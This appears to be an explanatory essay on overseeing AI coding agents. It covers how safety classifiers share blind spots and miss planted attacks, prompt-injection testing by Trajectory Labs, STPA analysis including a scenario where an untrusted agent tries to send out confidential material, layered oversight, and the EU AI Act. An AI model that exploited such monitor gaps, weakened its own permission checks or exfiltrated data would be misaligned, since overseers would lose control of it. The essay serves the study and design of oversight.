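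### The same blind spot twice

Anthropic's testers tended to miss the same commands as the automatic check, and two automatic checks can also miss the same actions. If two classifiers each miss 17% of dangerous actions independently, together they miss 2.9%. But suppose 10% of dangerous actions get past every classifier of this type, perhaps because the user's words seem to give permission, and each classifier's other misses are independent. Two classifiers together would then miss 10.5%, and adding a third would hardly help.

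An agent and a classifier built on related models may also share blind spots. When Anthropic first described the classifier, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agents it checks. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier prevents that reasoning from misleading it, but both models still read the same user messages and could misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

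A second safeguard therefore adds the most protection when it works differently from the first. If the programmer removes her agent's permission to write to the accounting folder, the agent can't write there even if it misreads her instructions. She could also have a program compare each new address on an order with the one in the customer's account, a check that requires no judgement about what she meant.

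### Who watches the monitor?

A person who watched the classifier for mistakes would have an even worse version of Mackworth's task. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 17% of those, only about one action in 5,900 is a harmful one that it missed. It makes more sense to plant harmful actions and count how many the classifier catches.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing a classifier for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had never shown Anthropic some of the attacks in the second test, so the improvement can't come only from fitting the classifier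 to known examples. The 7% applies to artificial attacks, not to honest misunderstandings, which are probably more common in ordinary work.

Excellent test results sometimes show little about how well a monitor works. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. But with permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for the check to prevent.

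The agent also mustn't be able to weaken its own monitor. Anthropic instructs the classifier to block changes to the agent's permission settings, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a settings file inside a project can't switch the session to automatic checking. Otherwise, anyone who could edit the project, including the agent, might decide how closely the user supervises the agent.

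The programmer's managers and the supplier still have to decide what miss rate is acceptable, pay for the tests and delay a release if the results are bad, because the programmer can't make these decisions herself.

### The organisation as a controller

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) treats safety as a control problem for a whole society. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described six levels: government, regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the work itself. Laws, budgets and instructions pass down the levels, and reports about what is happening pass up. He argued that managing risk requires a closed feedback loop with an explicit safety target and a measurement of how safe the work is.

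His levels help explain why people gradually stop following rules even when nobody decides to abandon them. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises his argument that people never follow rules to the letter in practice, and that under pressure their work migrates towards the boundary of safe operation. Each small saving in time seems harmless because the previous one caused no harm.

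Users of coding agents may be drifting in this way. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking for approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. The company can see this trend, while an individual user notices only that a prompt no longer interrupts her.

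To control such a drift, a manager needs the same things as a helmsman. *Safety management* (Rollenhagen and Wahlström, 2014) lists four conditions for control: a model of the system, observability, controllability and a preference function, which ranks the possible outcomes. If the shop's manager sees only how many changes the agents complete each week, the disappearance of their safeguards looks like an improvement.

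Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed this approach into an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure of control at any level, from a machine to a regulator. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that a system is safe while its controllers keep it within limits called safety constraints. A system can leave those limits even if every component behaves as its designers intended. For example, the software in the Tempe test car withheld hard braking as Uber's engineers had planned, so an investigator looking only for a broken part would have found nothing wrong with that decision.

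### One unsafe control action, worked through

Leveson's method for finding such problems before an accident is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps, which the shop could apply to the agent that put wrong addresses on a batch of orders.

The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. In this example, the loss is that a stranger receives a customer's parcel, and the hazard is that parcels with wrong addresses are awaiting collection.

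The second step is to draw the control structure. The manager sets rules for the programmer, the programmer instructs the agent and can withdraw its access to live orders, and the agent changes the orders. Each command is a downward arrow, and each report is an upward arrow. A missing upward arrow shows that a controller is acting without feedback.

Third, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for the command to withdraw the agent's access.

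| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| She doesn't give it | The agent keeps entering wrong addresses |
| She gives it in the wrong situation | The agent is halfway through converting the order records |
| She gives it too early or too late | The courier has already collected the parcels |
| She keeps it in force for the wrong length of time | She restores access before anyone has found the cause |

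*From Silos to Systems* (2024) lists five parts of a complete description: the controller, the type of failure, the control action, the context and the hazard. A complete description of the third row would be that the agent is entering wrong addresses (context) and the programmer (controller) withdraws its access to live orders (control action) too late (type of failure), which leaves misaddressed parcels ready for collection (hazard).

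The last step is to find out why a sensible person might do this. Thomas (2013) notes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that controllers choose their actions using a model of the process, and that accidents often happen when that model is wrong. The programmer may believe that the agent is working on a test copy. Her dashboard may show only that the agent finished without errors. She may know about the wrong addresses but have orders to ship every parcel the same day. Or she may give the command in time, but a program that is already connected may keep its access.

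Each explanation calls for a different fix, and telling the programmer to be quicker would not help with any of them. The first needs a display that shows which database is in use, and the second needs an independent check of addresses. For the third, the manager has to change the same-day delivery rule, and for the fourth, someone has to test the command on a running agent.

The analysis can also show how much time an organisational rule takes from the supervisor. With the error at 2 p.m., the courier due at 5 p.m. and an hour and a half of repairs, she has until 3:30 to notice. Suppose she can't start the repair until the agent has lost its access, and she needs a manager's consent to withdraw it. If getting consent takes 40 minutes, she has to notice by 2:50. The rule cuts her time to notice from 90 minutes to 50, and removing it would restore those 40 minutes without training or a better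 display.

### Trying the method on frontier AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an AI company whose staff use an agent that may not be trustworthy for research. He listed 18 hazards and worked through one. In one scenario, the security team detects that the agent has tried to send confidential material out of the company, but shuts it down too late. Mylius traces this delay to pressure to finish important research, a mistaken belief that closer monitoring would be enough, and a security team without the authority to overrule the research managers. A better detector would not address these causes, because the team had already detected the attempt.

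Mylius compared his findings with an existing sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and found causes that the sketch had not made explicit. But the sketch was not meant to be complete, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in existing systems. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but that judgement was made in hindsight and concerns conventional software.

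STPA lists ways a system can fail but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. It also depends on the analysts modeling the control structure correctly, which is difficult for systems that change. Barrett and colleagues leave out systems with several AI agents, with no single controller, or with AI that modifies itself. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a constraint for one kind of change. If a model's abilities or autonomy exceed what the safeguards were designed for, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The shop could apply this constraint by limiting an agent to a test database whenever the supplier replaces the model, until the new version passes the shop's own tests.

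### Oversight in three layers

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a more general plan for deciding who should supervise what. They describe human oversight as a control loop in which people monitor an AI system, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide whether to act, and intervene. People then observe the effects when they next monitor the system.

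They run this loop in at least three layers. Take their example of an AI system that looks for bleeding in brain scans:

- **Real-time:** a radiologist notices a wrong finding and corrects the report for that patient.
- **Systemic:** a developer sees that the system's accuracy is drifting over many patients and retrains it.
- **Compliance:** a hospital's compliance officer uses reports about patients to enforce the rules, and can demand retraining.

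One person may work in more than one layer, and people in different layers pass information to each other. The radiologist can't retrain the system, but can report a pattern of errors to someone who can.

The slower layers are useful because they combine many people's experience. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one session in 1,000. A programmer who runs five sessions a day will see this about once in 200 working days, too rarely to learn when to expect it. In a company with 200 such programmers, it happens about once a day, and someone who collects the reports may see a pattern within weeks. But that person can't help with an error as it happens, so the systemic layer can't replace the real-time one.

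Gaube and colleagues break the supervisor's two main tasks into questions that a company can answer about a particular job. For monitoring, the questions are whether the supervisor has the right information, can detect the relevant signs in it, and interprets them correctly. For intervention, they are whether she is able to act, which includes having the authority and skill, and whether there is an action that would work in the circumstances. A programmer who has to wait 40 minutes for consent fails the test of being able to act, however good her display is.

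The framework is an untested proposal. Gaube and colleagues filled in its template for four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each rely on the other, which can make two people worse than one. Suppose one overseer alone would catch half of the errors, but each of two relaxes enough to catch only a quarter. The pair will then catch 44% if their misses are independent, and never more than 50%. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but they have not yet measured whether the template does so. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents.

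### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns part of this into law for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit decisions. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, and must enable the overseers to:

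- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

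Most of these requirements match the conditions for control, including the often forgotten condition that a stop must leave the system in a safe state. The second requirement, awareness of automation bias, is the weakest. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias, so a provider might make every overseer aware of it without reducing it. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, so a company could give a reviewer everything on the list even if that reviewer still misses most errors.

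These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. Some papers still give the original date for these duties, 2 August 2026, which remains the Act's general application date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows.

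Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but whether they are high-risk depends largely on their intended use. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, while the shop's coding agent probably would not. The paper also argues that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

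The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before AI agents were in wide use, and its first duties for high-risk systems will apply more than six and a half years later. Regulation this slow can't correct particular faults in agents that change every few months, but it can set requirements that stay useful as the agents change, such as a way to stop the agent safely and an overseer with the authority to use it.

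### Blame without control

Someone who can't control a system may still be blamed when it fails. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, and they cite M. C. Elish's 2019 work on overseers who become scapegoats. Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

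Uber's operator in Tempe partly fits this description. She had some control, since she could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe by watching the road. But the engineers had designed the software to rely on her only when it was too late for a handover. Explaining the crash only by her distraction leaves that design in place for the next operator.

An approval prompt can create the same problem because it records that a particular person agreed. If employees at hundreds of companies approved dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, each company might discipline one employee for carelessness, even though a failure that common points to a fault in the arrangement rather than in the employees.

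There are still reasons to make someone responsible. Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight must be explicitly assigned because it doesn't happen by itself, and their hiring case shows what can go wrong when it's unclear how two people share a duty. A named person can also refuse to continue without the means to do the job, and can explain afterwards what happened. That person may owe an explanation for a harm without being to blame for it, as Baum and colleagues argue about the leader of a research group.

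The objection and the reply are compatible if each person answers only for what they can observe and change. The programmer can answer for her instructions and for stopping the agent when she sees a fault. The supplier answers for the classifier's miss rate, which it can measure but she can't. If the shop's manager wants to keep control over withdrawing the agent's access, the manager has to be reachable before the courier comes and should explain why the parcels left.
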